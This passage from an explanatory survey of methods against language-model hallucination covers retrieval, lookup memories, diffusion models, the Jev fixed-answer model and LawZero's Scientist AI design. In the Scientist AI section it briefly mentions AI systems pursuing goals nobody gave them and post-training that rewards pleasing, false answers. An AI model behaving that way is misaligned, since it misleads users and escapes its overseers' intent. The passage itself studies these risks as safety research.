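δ(x) = log p_small(x) − log p_large(x)

The average of δ over the tokens the smaller model might generate measures how much its predictions differ overall from the larger model's. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much that difference varies from token to token. Whenever the smaller model gave an unusually low probability to the larger model's most likely token, a program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for the next few tokens. The goal was to cut the variance, by half in the best settings, without changing the average.

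This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from about 35% to 13%. The answers stayed the same length and contained at most 10% fewer claims, so the models did not improve simply by writing less.

The result suggests that a brief correction can prevent many later errors, but the method is not practical, because anyone who can run the larger model could use it to write the answer. The larger model's probabilities also determine when the program steps in and which tokens become less likely, so the improvement may come partly from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti selected the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes the reduction as an upper limit. The results for the Qwen and OLMo models came from only about 20 answers each.

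In a second experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But the experiment included only cases where the second claim had been unsupported, so almost any change to the text in between would have led the model to write a supported claim in some of those cases.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model does not have to write from left to right. It typically starts with a row of blanks, estimates token probabilities for all of them at once, and fills in some. It then repeats this, using the text on both sides of each remaining blank. In principle, such a model could plan the end of a sentence before the beginning and go back to correct mistakes.

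Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared two of these models with conventional ones. They paired LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, which is similar in size and network design but was trained separately. The second pair, Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, gives a better comparison because Dream-7B's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights and trained them further for diffusion. All four were base models. The tests included 5,000 questions based on Wikipedia and 2,000 requests to describe species or medicines that do not exist.

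| Model | Method | Wrong, of questions answered | Right, of all questions | Treated an invented name as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Word by word | 85.9% | 10.3% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 3.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word by word | 89.1% | 9.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every measure in the table, and a smaller share of the claims in their long answers was correct. Guo and Tan say this is partly because neither model could change a token after filling it in. An early mistake therefore stayed in the text, as LeCun assumes it does in word-by-word generation, and the model had to fit the rest of the answer around it. For example, a model might place a number or a programming keyword far ahead in the answer, then drift from the question into a mathematics problem that led up to it.

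The comparison is therefore weak evidence about diffusion models that can revise their text. Newer methods allow this, but Guo and Tan did not test them. They found that Dream's long answers improved when it took more steps to write them, but LLaDA's did not, perhaps because LLaDA still filled in the blanks mostly from left to right. The tests also required longer passages than either model had learned to fill at once, and Dream may have lost some of Qwen's knowledge during its further training.

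Results for models with post-training were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, which its developers adapted from the conventional Ling-mini-2.0, treated 39% of invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling. But nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals began with the same stock phrase, so it may simply have learned to refuse more often. On the Wikipedia questions, 9.5% of LLaDA2.0-mini's answers were right, compared with 9.0% of Ling's.

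A diffusion model that could revise its text freely would still be subject to the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived, if it learned to match the same training text.

### Energy-based models and world models

LeCun's own proposals change more than the order in which words are generated. An energy-based model gives a single score, called an energy, to a question and a complete answer. A lower energy means a better fit between the two. To answer a question, the system searches for a response with low energy, and it can revise any part of a draft during the search.

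LeCun points out that probabilistic models are a special case of energy-based models, in which the energy is like a negative logarithm of probability. A conventional model that gives an answer a probability of 0.001 assigns it an energy of about 6.9. An energy-based system differs from a conventional one in how it uses the score and how developers train it. Scoring whole answers could help it avoid contradictions between the beginning and the end. But a false birthday fits the question as well as the true one, and the model can give the false date a higher energy only if it has learned something that counts against that date.

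LeCun's main alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model learns to predict an abstract representation of what it will observe next, without predicting every detail. LeCun wants to train such models on video and other sensory data so that they learn how the world works, much as infants do. A planner would then use the resulting "world model" to predict the results of possible actions and choose the ones that best meet its objectives, within built-in safety limits. The design includes latent variables for aspects of a situation that the system cannot observe. By trying different values, the system could consider several possible outcomes and estimate its uncertainty.

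A world model might prevent errors that come from misunderstanding physical situations, such as the advice to walk to a car wash. It is less clear how it would prevent invented dissertation titles, because a real title can't be inferred from how the physical world works. The system would presumably have to get such facts from an external source or from the large, persistent memory that LeCun also wants it to have.

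The lecture does not settle whether energy-based models or JEPA would hallucinate less than a conventional language model of similar size and training data. Its experimental results are for image tasks such as classification and depth estimation. For factual questions, LeCun relies on the argument about compounding errors and on what the designs could do in principle.

### Changes inside the network

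A network's internal design can also change while it still writes one token at a time. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B to process each input in several parallel streams. Each stream had its own small set of added weights, and a penalty during training discouraged the streams from representing the input in the same way. The network then combined the streams to predict the next token.

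The idea comes from investing, where a portfolio of different assets is less risky than one whose assets all rise and fall together. If P streams each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ)

With four uncorrelated streams, the variance falls by 75%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls by only 7.5%, so extra streams help little unless their errors differ.

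Chakrabarti and Balachundhar compared this model with a single-stream version that had about the same number of added weights and the same training data. They report that hallucinations fell by an average of 14.6% across six benchmarks, and by up to 25.6% on one. However, these figures are relative increases in the scores, using the best number of streams for each benchmark. The largest gain was on HaluEval's summarization test, in which a model judges whether a given text contains a hallucination, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The score rose from 0.400 to 0.502, which means the error rate fell from 60.0% to 49.8%, a reduction of 17%.

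The method did not improve recall of facts. On TriviaQA and PopQA, two standard sets of factual questions, the single-stream version did best. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar expected this, because parallel streams add no new knowledge. The results suggest that a small model can get better at checking text against a source without more data or many more weights, but they do not show that it would invent fewer facts or references.

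The transformer also has proven limits in combining facts. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists many people's mothers and many women's professions, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single transformer layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

Here n is the number of people in each list, H is the number of attention heads (the parts of the layer that gather information from other tokens), d is how many numbers each head produces, and p is the layer's precision in bits. The layer has to compress the list of professions into a limited number of bits before it has identified John's mother. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the limit is about 5,300 people. At 100,000 people, the layer would be wrong at least 32% of the time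 on average over all possible lists and questions.

Real models have many layers, so one layer could identify the mother and a later one could identify her profession. Peng and colleagues also show that multilayer transformers cannot solve some longer chains of this kind, but only for large enough problems and under an unproved assumption about how much memory certain computations need. The single-layer limit extends beyond transformers, since *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar one for state-space models, another network design.

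These theorems concern facts that are already in the prompt, so they may help explain some intrinsic hallucinations but not invented sources. Writing word by word can even help a model combine such facts, because it can split a hard question into two easy ones. For example, the model can first write the name of John's mother, then use that name to look up her profession.

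## The view that facts belong outside the network

A new way of generating text helps little if the network has no reliable record of the relevant fact. Some researchers therefore want to move facts out of the weights and into documents, databases or lookup tables that the system consults as it writes. A related approach leaves the model unchanged and releases only output that passes a check or comes from a fixed list.

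### Why weights store facts poorly

The weights that store a model's facts also encode grammar and style. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, list three consequences. A fact has to appear many times in training before a model can reproduce it reliably. Nobody can trace a fact in the network to a source, and training a model to remove one fact tends to damage related ones.

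The weights also have little room for facts. Zhao and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of training text from Wikipedia, which yielded 54.6 million separate facts, and their largest model has 382 million weights. That is seven weights per fact, even if the network stored nothing else. Facts therefore have to share weights, and the network retains what many facts have in common better than the details of any one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Napoleon's birth on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. Everyone has a mother and a birthplace, so that pattern is worth learning. The names and the date are useful only for Napoleon, and a model that has lost them can still write a convincing sentence with different ones.

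Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University, add in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that recall uses up computation because a transformer has no built-in way to look something up. They cite an earlier analysis of how one model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's internal state at the last word represented the country of Wales. It represented the wife of a Prince of Wales by the fifth layer, and Diana herself only in the sixth.

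External storage also lets a program detect missing facts. If no document gives someone's birthday, a database search returns nothing, whereas a network still assigns some probability to every date. A database built from the training corpus would still lack the facts absent from that corpus, whose share the singleton rate estimates, but the system could abstain when a search returns nothing.

### Retrieval at answer time

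The most common design, retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model's weights. A program first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, often by computing an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) combines this with keyword search, which is better at finding exact technical terms. The program then adds the best passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer.

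*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, relied on an outdated standard for how American federal courts judge abortion restrictions. The tool used the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which asked whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply a more lenient test called rational basis review.

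A retrieval system could make this mistake in several ways. The index might lack *Dobbs*, or the search might miss it, leaving the model to answer from its weights. The search might instead return *Casey* or one of the many decisions that applied it, since they discuss the same subject in similar words and their text doesn't show that they are out of date. If the system does find *Dobbs*, the model could misread it, because the opinion describes the old standard at length before rejecting it. The model could also read *Dobbs* correctly and still answer from its weights. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may stay closer to its training data than to the retrieved text when it has seen far more text in support of another rule, which may be the case here because *Casey* was the law for thirty years.

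Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which of these happened, but the remedies differ. A fuller index fixes the first problem but doesn't help with the last.

### How legal research tools performed

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these tools because their makers had made strong claims about them without publishing evidence. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its competitor Thomson Reuters said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero.

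The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before running the test, so they could not drop inconvenient ones later. They tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, did not address the question or failed to cite proper sources.

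All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. It was accurate on 42% of the questions, and Lexis+ AI on 65%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which largely explains its low hallucination rate. When only complete answers are counted, both Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated in more than 40% of them, compared with roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI.

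Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In a trial before the main test, Ask Practical Law AI received a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. The tool did not correct this and added more false information about the case. The promise of "hallucination-free linked" citations could still be literally true of such a tool, because a link can open a real case that does not support the sentence next to it.

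Retrieval is hard in law because the answer to a question may be spread over several decisions, and whether a decision applies depends on its court and date as well as its wording. The results are also more than two years old, and the products and their underlying models have since changed. But HalluHard, the 2026 test of long answers with citations, found much the same weakness in newer models with web search. These models rarely invented sources but often made claims that went beyond what the sources supported.

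A second check against the documents can catch some of these errors. Joseph built a system for engineering questions that splits a draft into claims, turns each claim into a question and answers it from the retrieved documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it searches again. FactScore, an automatic measure of the share of supported facts, was 60.8% with retrieval alone and 71.4% with the extra checking. Joseph attributes 8% of the remaining errors to outdated engineering standards, the same kind of problem as citing *Casey* after 2022. The test was small and used old models such as Mistral 7B, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

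### Models trained to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues changed the training as well. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used the results to train a smaller model to mark the rest of the corpus. They stored each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. In the training text, they inserted a lookup request and its result just before each marked value.

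During pretraining, Zhao and colleagues leave the retrieved values out of the usual penalty for poor predictions. Training therefore doesn't push the model to memorize a fact such as Napoleon's birthday, but it still teaches the model when to look one up and how to phrase the request. When the finished model writes a request, a program finds the closest match in the database and adds the value to the text, and the model continues from there.

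They trained four small networks from scratch this way, and four more with the same designs on the same text but without lookups. The table shows the FactScore of the biographies the networks wrote. FactScore here is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports.

| Network | Ordinary training | Trained to look facts up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million weights | 10.7 | 20.6 |
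| Llama 2 design, 176 million weights | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million weights | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 31.9 |

The largest lookup model made about 34 claims per biography and its ordinary counterpart about 32, so the improvement did not come from writing less. The lookup model also scored close to the 34.0 of Meta's Llama 2 7B, a network 18 times its size. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparisons with models trained on the wider web are not quite fair, since theirs learned only from Wikipedia.

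Switching off the database lowered the largest model's score from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below its ordinary counterpart's. Most of the relevant facts were therefore outside the weights, as intended. On T-REx, a test of completing short factual statements, the score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, so the weights still held some facts or let the model make good guesses.

This design's advantage over ordinary retrieval is less clear. Zhao and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-2 network with 355 million weights the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. The lookup version scored higher on biographies, 23.9 to 20.1, but retrieval scored higher on T-REx, 75.8% to 58.7%, perhaps because whole articles contain more than the database does. The two methods can also work together.

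Lookups have the clearest advantage when someone wants to remove a fact. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with 200 invented authors by deleting the database entries that covered 5% of the data. The system then behaved like one that had never learned those facts, according to the benchmark's statistical test, and it kept the rest of its knowledge. The best competing method, which retrains the weights, made the model somewhat worse in general. Correcting a false entry should be just as simple once someone notices it.

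Even the best of these models wrote biographies in which about two-thirds of the claims were unsupported. The database can contain mistakes, and because the search accepts approximate matches, it can return a fact about the wrong person. Much knowledge also doesn't fit the format. An entry could record that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, but not the court's reasoning. Nobody knows yet whether the gains would hold in a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

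### A lookup table inside the network

Cheng and colleagues put the memory inside the network, in a module called Engram. At each position in the text, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a very large table. Each row is a list of numbers learned in training. The network then computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the retrieved rows to use and can move towards zero when the rows don't suit the context. Cheng and colleagues found that the gate opened for names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way".

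They compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model had 55 specialized experts instead of 72, to make room for the table. A third model had a table more than three times as large and 39.5 billion weights in all.

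| Test | No table | Engram | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

The memory improved factual recall less than reasoning, although one might expect the opposite. For models of equal size, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and by only 0.2 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, but by 5 points on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the work that the table saves the early layers. The fifth layer of the Engram model corresponded most closely to about the twelfth layer of the comparison model.

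Engram seems to store facts. With its table switched off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues caution that a network trained with the table is bound to do worse without it. Together with the small gain in recall, these scores suggest that facts largely moved from the experts to the table, and that the model did not learn many more of them.

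This kind of memory also lacks the main advantages of a database. A row has no readable entry for Kalai's dissertation that anyone could correct or trace to a source, and unrelated phrases can share a row. A lookup also never returns an empty result, because the formula always leads to some row. The scores above measure accuracy, so they don't show whether Engram makes a model more likely to abstain. Engram may help factual reliability most indirectly, by making a model better at using the documents that a retrieval system gives it. In a test that hides several items in a long text and asks for all of them, the share found rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

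### Proofs that a program has checked

A system can also let a model write freely and release only the output that passes a strict check. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do this. The model writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the program rejects the proof, the model can try again, and the user never sees the failed attempts. As long as the checker has no bugs, any proof the system releases is valid, no matter how often the model hallucinated along the way.

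An accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but that statement may not be the one someone intended to prove. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The requirement should also state that the output contains the same items as the input. A proof from contradictory assumptions is also uninformative, because any statement follows from them.

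Formal languages have conventions that can change what a statement means. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so it is true that one natural number minus another is never negative, but this is useless to someone who means ordinary subtraction. A person who understands both the problem and the language therefore has to read the statement and its definitions to check that they match what was intended. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, but no checker can do it alone, because the intention exists only in somebody's head or in an informal description.

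The check covers only the formal text, so the model can still exaggerate the result when it explains its theorem in English. A proof also cannot establish when Kalai finished his dissertation unless the date, or something that implies it, is among the assumptions. Proof does not apply to most of the fabrications people worry about, such as false citations and invented biographies. To detect those, a system has to compare the claim with a record.

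### Answers from a fixed list

Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, answers three kinds of question without writing text. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains that the user supplies text or data and asks Jev to estimate the probability that a statement is true, choose from a list of options or place something on a scale. The user defines the possible answers in advance. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), states in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "*can't* hallucinate".

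This is true of fabrication, in the sense that Jev cannot produce a name or citation that the user has not supplied, but not of hallucination in general. Suppose someone asks Jev when Kalai's dissertation appeared and offers the three years that the chatbots gave: 2002, 2005 and 2007. Jev would have to pick one, and all three are wrong. Cornelißen (2026) likewise notes in *Jev* that the design rules out answers of the wrong type but not hallucinations.

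In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) measured how often Jev's valid answers are right by sending it about 346,000 requests from 37 public datasets. Jev correctly classified 96.5% of film reviews as positive or negative, 79.7% of banking queries into one of 77 categories, and 58.5% of short texts by emotion, although the labels in the emotion dataset are unreliable.

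Users can add an option for "none of these". In one dataset with 150 kinds of request, Jev chose this option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged to none of them, and 94.1% of the requests it put there did belong there. A fixed list therefore allows abstention only if the user includes such an option. The user also has to know the candidates beforehand, and *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports a maximum of 255 options. That is plenty for routing a support request, but a fixed list can't help someone find a dissertation title they don't know.

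Jev attaches a probability to every answer, so a program can act on the confident ones and pass the rest to a person. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy on the banking queries rose from 79.7% to 96.3%. When Jev chose from a list, its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points overall, but by 28 points on the emotion dataset. TypeSafe calls the probabilities calibrated, but *Jev-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, warns that a probability isn't calibrated just because a model returns it directly.

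Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no such model can be calibrated for every user. Suppose Jev gives a certain kind of email a 70% chance of being spam, and this is correct at a company where half of all email is spam. At a second company, spam and legitimate mail each look the same as they do at the first, but only 10% of email is spam. The correct figure is then about 21%, but Jev would still give 70% because its input includes the email but not the company's spam rate. Users can correct for this with a few hundred labeled examples of their own, though this makes the model somewhat less convenient.

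Restricting the output doesn't require a new network either. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They assigned each permitted answer a one-token code, read the model's probabilities for those codes and ignored all other tokens. Like Jev, Qwen then couldn't invent an option. Jev scored higher on 27 of the 37 datasets, but the two were equally well calibrated on average. TypeSafe describes Jev's architecture as new but hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell whether Jev's lead comes from the design, the training or the data.

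### Using a fixed-answer model as a checker

A model that returns only a probability could still make text more reliable by checking what another model writes. Deußer and colleagues tested whether Jev could tell if a document supported a claim. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 78.6%, compared with 76.9% for Qwen and 50% for random guessing. Jev's score ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% depending on where the claims came from.

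Suppose a retrieval system writes 100 claims, of which 20 lack support, and Jev judges both supported and unsupported claims correctly 78.6% of the time. It would remove about 16 of the unsupported claims and about 17 of the 80 supported ones. The user would see 67 claims, about 6% of them unsupported, down from 20%, but more than half of the removed claims would be supported ones. A stricter threshold would remove more of both kinds.

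The check also depends on the document being correct. If the search had returned *Casey*, Jev could correctly find that the document supports the undue burden standard, and the lawyer would still get the wrong law. LawZero would also use a predictor to check other systems, but would train it to estimate whether a statement is true, not just whether a particular document supports it.

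## The view that a predictor should be honest by design

Like Jev, Scientist AI would answer with probabilities instead of prose. Most of LawZero's proposal concerns what those probabilities should mean and how a model could learn them. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million in donations, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had outlined Scientist AI's design a few months earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed it more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

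They worry mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and less about hallucination. They blame two features of current training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who often write to persuade, and post-training rewards it for answers that people like. Both can also lead the model to make false statements. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

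A predictor is honest in this narrow sense if its answers depend on its data and starting assumptions, not on what those answers will bring about. LawZero would therefore train it under consequence invariance, a rule against rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it has too little data or computation.

### Two kinds of probability

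The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model can also compute a probability for that sentence, but it would be the probability of those words appearing at a given point in a text.

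Rewording a statement can change its probability as a continuation of a text, but not its probability of being true. "Kalai's dissertation dates from 2001" and "The year of Kalai's dissertation is 2001" mean the same thing, so the Predictor should give both the same high probability. A language model has to divide probability between them, so giving more to one leaves less for the other. Probabilities of truth can also be multiplied across the steps of an argument. If the first step has a 90% chance of being true, and the second an 80% chance given the first, there is a 72% chance that both are true. Multiplying the probabilities of the words would give only the probability of that wording.

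The difference matters most for facts missing from the training data. For an unknown person's birthday, an ideal Predictor would give each date a probability of about 0.3%, which correctly reflects the lack of information, whereas a language model tends to write a specific date. Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate applies to models that write statements, not to a system that only rates them. But the Predictor, like Jev, needs something else to propose the statements it rates, such as possible titles for a person's dissertation.

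Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle do everything a language model does, because someone could ask it which word comes next in a text. It would then predict what people write, including their mistakes. But the question would make clear that the answer was about the text, not the world.

### Recording who said what

The first step is contextualization, which rewrites the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A record counts as a factual observation if it contains a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that although the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, it is true that Ptolemy wrote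 that it does. Even "Hello!" becomes a true statement when it is rewritten to include who said it.

In an invented example, five health websites state that Coldex, a lozenge, shortens colds, while a small trial finds that colds last about seven days with or without it. Contextualization would turn the websites' claims into five communication acts, such as "Website A stated on 3 March 2025 that Coldex shortens colds", and the trial's measurements into a set of factual observations. No record would state whether Coldex works.

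An ordinary language model learns from the five pages that "Coldex" tends to be followed by "shortens colds", and each further copy strengthens the association. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They expect a language model trained on it to repeat the claim unless later training corrects this. With contextualized data, the repetition would mainly teach the system about the people who make the claim.

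The same treatment would apply to documents the system looks up while answering. It could have helped the legal research tool that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* after the Supreme Court had overruled it. One contextualized record would state that the Court adopted the "undue burden" test in 1992, and another would state that it rejected the test in 2022. The system would still have to work out which rule applies now, but the records would not present the old rule as current law.

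The boundary between the two kinds of record is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as another. But the 2026 paper also treats published scientific theories as communication acts, and allows the designers to give some scientific statements factual status. Someone would therefore have to decide which findings are settled. A mistake could be serious, because the Predictor takes factual observations as given instead of weighing them against other evidence.

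### Truth as a hidden cause

Whether Coldex works is a latent variable, meaning that the system has to infer it from the records. The design requires such a variable for every claim. If a record shows that someone claimed X, the system's explanation of that record must include whether X is true, and it can also include other causes, such as the author's motives.

Suppose that 10% of cold remedies work, and that a website has a 60% chance of recommending a remedy that works and a 30% chance of recommending one that does not. The probability that it recommends Coldex is

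0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.33

The case in which Coldex works contributes 0.06 of this, so one recommendation raises the probability that it works from 10% to 0.06/0.33, or about 18%.

Five recommendations are much stronger evidence if the websites looked into the matter independently than if they all copied one press release. The trial counts against Coldex in both cases. If its result is three times as likely when Coldex does nothing as when it works, the probabilities that Coldex works are:

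| How the websites reached their claim | Without the trial | With the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78% | 54% |
| By copying one press release | 18% | 7% |

Training adjusts the system's estimates of latent variables, such as whether Coldex works and how reliable different sources are, to fit the records it has observed. A language model can reduce its training penalty just by learning that websites recommend Coldex, so it need not estimate whether Coldex works.

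Bengio and colleagues expect the system to explain records through facts about the world, because one fact can account for many records. For example, if Coldex does not work, that one fact would help explain the trial result, the negative reviews and the doubts of doctors writing in several languages. A system that only modeled how people talk would need a separate explanation for each.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

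The ideal answer to a question is what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining initial assumptions with all the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is any context supplied with it, and Dₙ is the set of n contextualized records. P₀ is the prior, which gives probabilities before the system has any data. The Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), approximates Pₙ(y | x).

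The prior favors simple theories. In the 2025 design, a theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable, so it must make the data 1,024 times more likely than its rival does for the two to become equally probable.

The posterior then averages the predictions of all theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, which can settle on one explanation even if another fits the data equally well. Suppose the risk of an action is 90% under one theory and 10% under another, and the two are equally probable. A model that settled on the second theory would give 10%, while the posterior average would be 50%.

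Nobody can calculate this average exactly for realistic questions. In an example from the 2025 proposal, it is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining. To say how likely rain is if the grass is wet, you have to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. The number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so the Predictor would be a neural network that learns to estimate the average.

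For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer generates intermediate statements that may be relevant to the answer. These resemble the steps a reasoning model writes out, except that the Predictor assigns each one a probability. The system draws a truth value for each statement from these probabilities, and the Predictor computes an answer given those values. The system repeats this process and averages the answers.

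In the Coldex example, the Predictor's quick first answer might be 40%. The Explainer then proposes that the five websites copied one press release. The Predictor gives this a probability of 90%, because the five pages use nearly the same words. If the statement is true, the probability that Coldex works is 7%, and if not, it is 54%. Over many draws, the average approaches

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 54% ≈ 12%

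With only ten draws, the statement might come out true every time, which would give 7%. More computation therefore makes the answer more stable. The system could also show the intermediate statement to the user, who would see that the low figure depends largely on whether the websites copied each other.

In 2025 the work was divided somewhat differently, with a "world model" that would generate theories of cause and effect and an "inference machine" that would answer questions by averaging over them. The world model would also produce artificial examples to train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go partly by learning from games it generated itself. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large network. Similarly, they argue, learning how the world works should take less data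 than learning to answer every question about it.

The comparison is limited because the rules of Go are known exactly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules from data. An error in the learned rules would carry over into every example generated from them.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

Ordinary software, which LawZero calls the scaffold, controls whether the system releases the Predictor's answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers chose, both if the system releases the answer and if it does not. If releasing the answer raises that probability too much, the system returns "noprediction".

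The comparison uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is much larger than a rise from 50% to 51%. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and the system would presumably withhold the figure.

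The software also has to handle forecasts that change what they predict, such as a published price forecast that can move the market. The system should release a figure that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If there are several such figures or none, the scaffold chooses what to release by rules that people can inspect.

The answer about Coldex would easily pass the harm check, so the user would see 12%. Because the check only assesses harm, it does not by itself produce an "I don't know". Bengio and colleagues describe a separate rule for that, with two thresholds. A system might report "true" above 95%, "false" below 5% and "unknown" in between. Under this rule, it would report "unknown" for Coldex, even though it gives the claim only a 12% chance of being true.

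### Why confident errors should become rare

Bengio and colleagues divide their case for the Predictor's accuracy into four components, A1 to A4. Contextualization gives the Predictor a well-defined target, because it learns from records of what happened instead of from unverified claims (A1). With latent variables, training then rewards the Predictor for explaining the records through facts, not for imitating what people say (A2).

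With more computation, the Predictor's answers should approach the Bayesian posterior (A3). The prior and the data determine the posterior, so each question has one right value, even if nobody can calculate it. For example, "the posterior probability that Coldex works is below 15%" is either true or false. If the Predictor's error is at most 3 percentage points, an answer of 12% means the posterior is between 9% and 15%.

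The claim most relevant to hallucination is that confident answers the data do not support become vanishingly rare with enough computation (A4). Bengio and colleagues define a failure using a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question in either of two cases:

- its answer is above 95% but the posterior is below 90%
- its answer is below 5% but the posterior is above 10%

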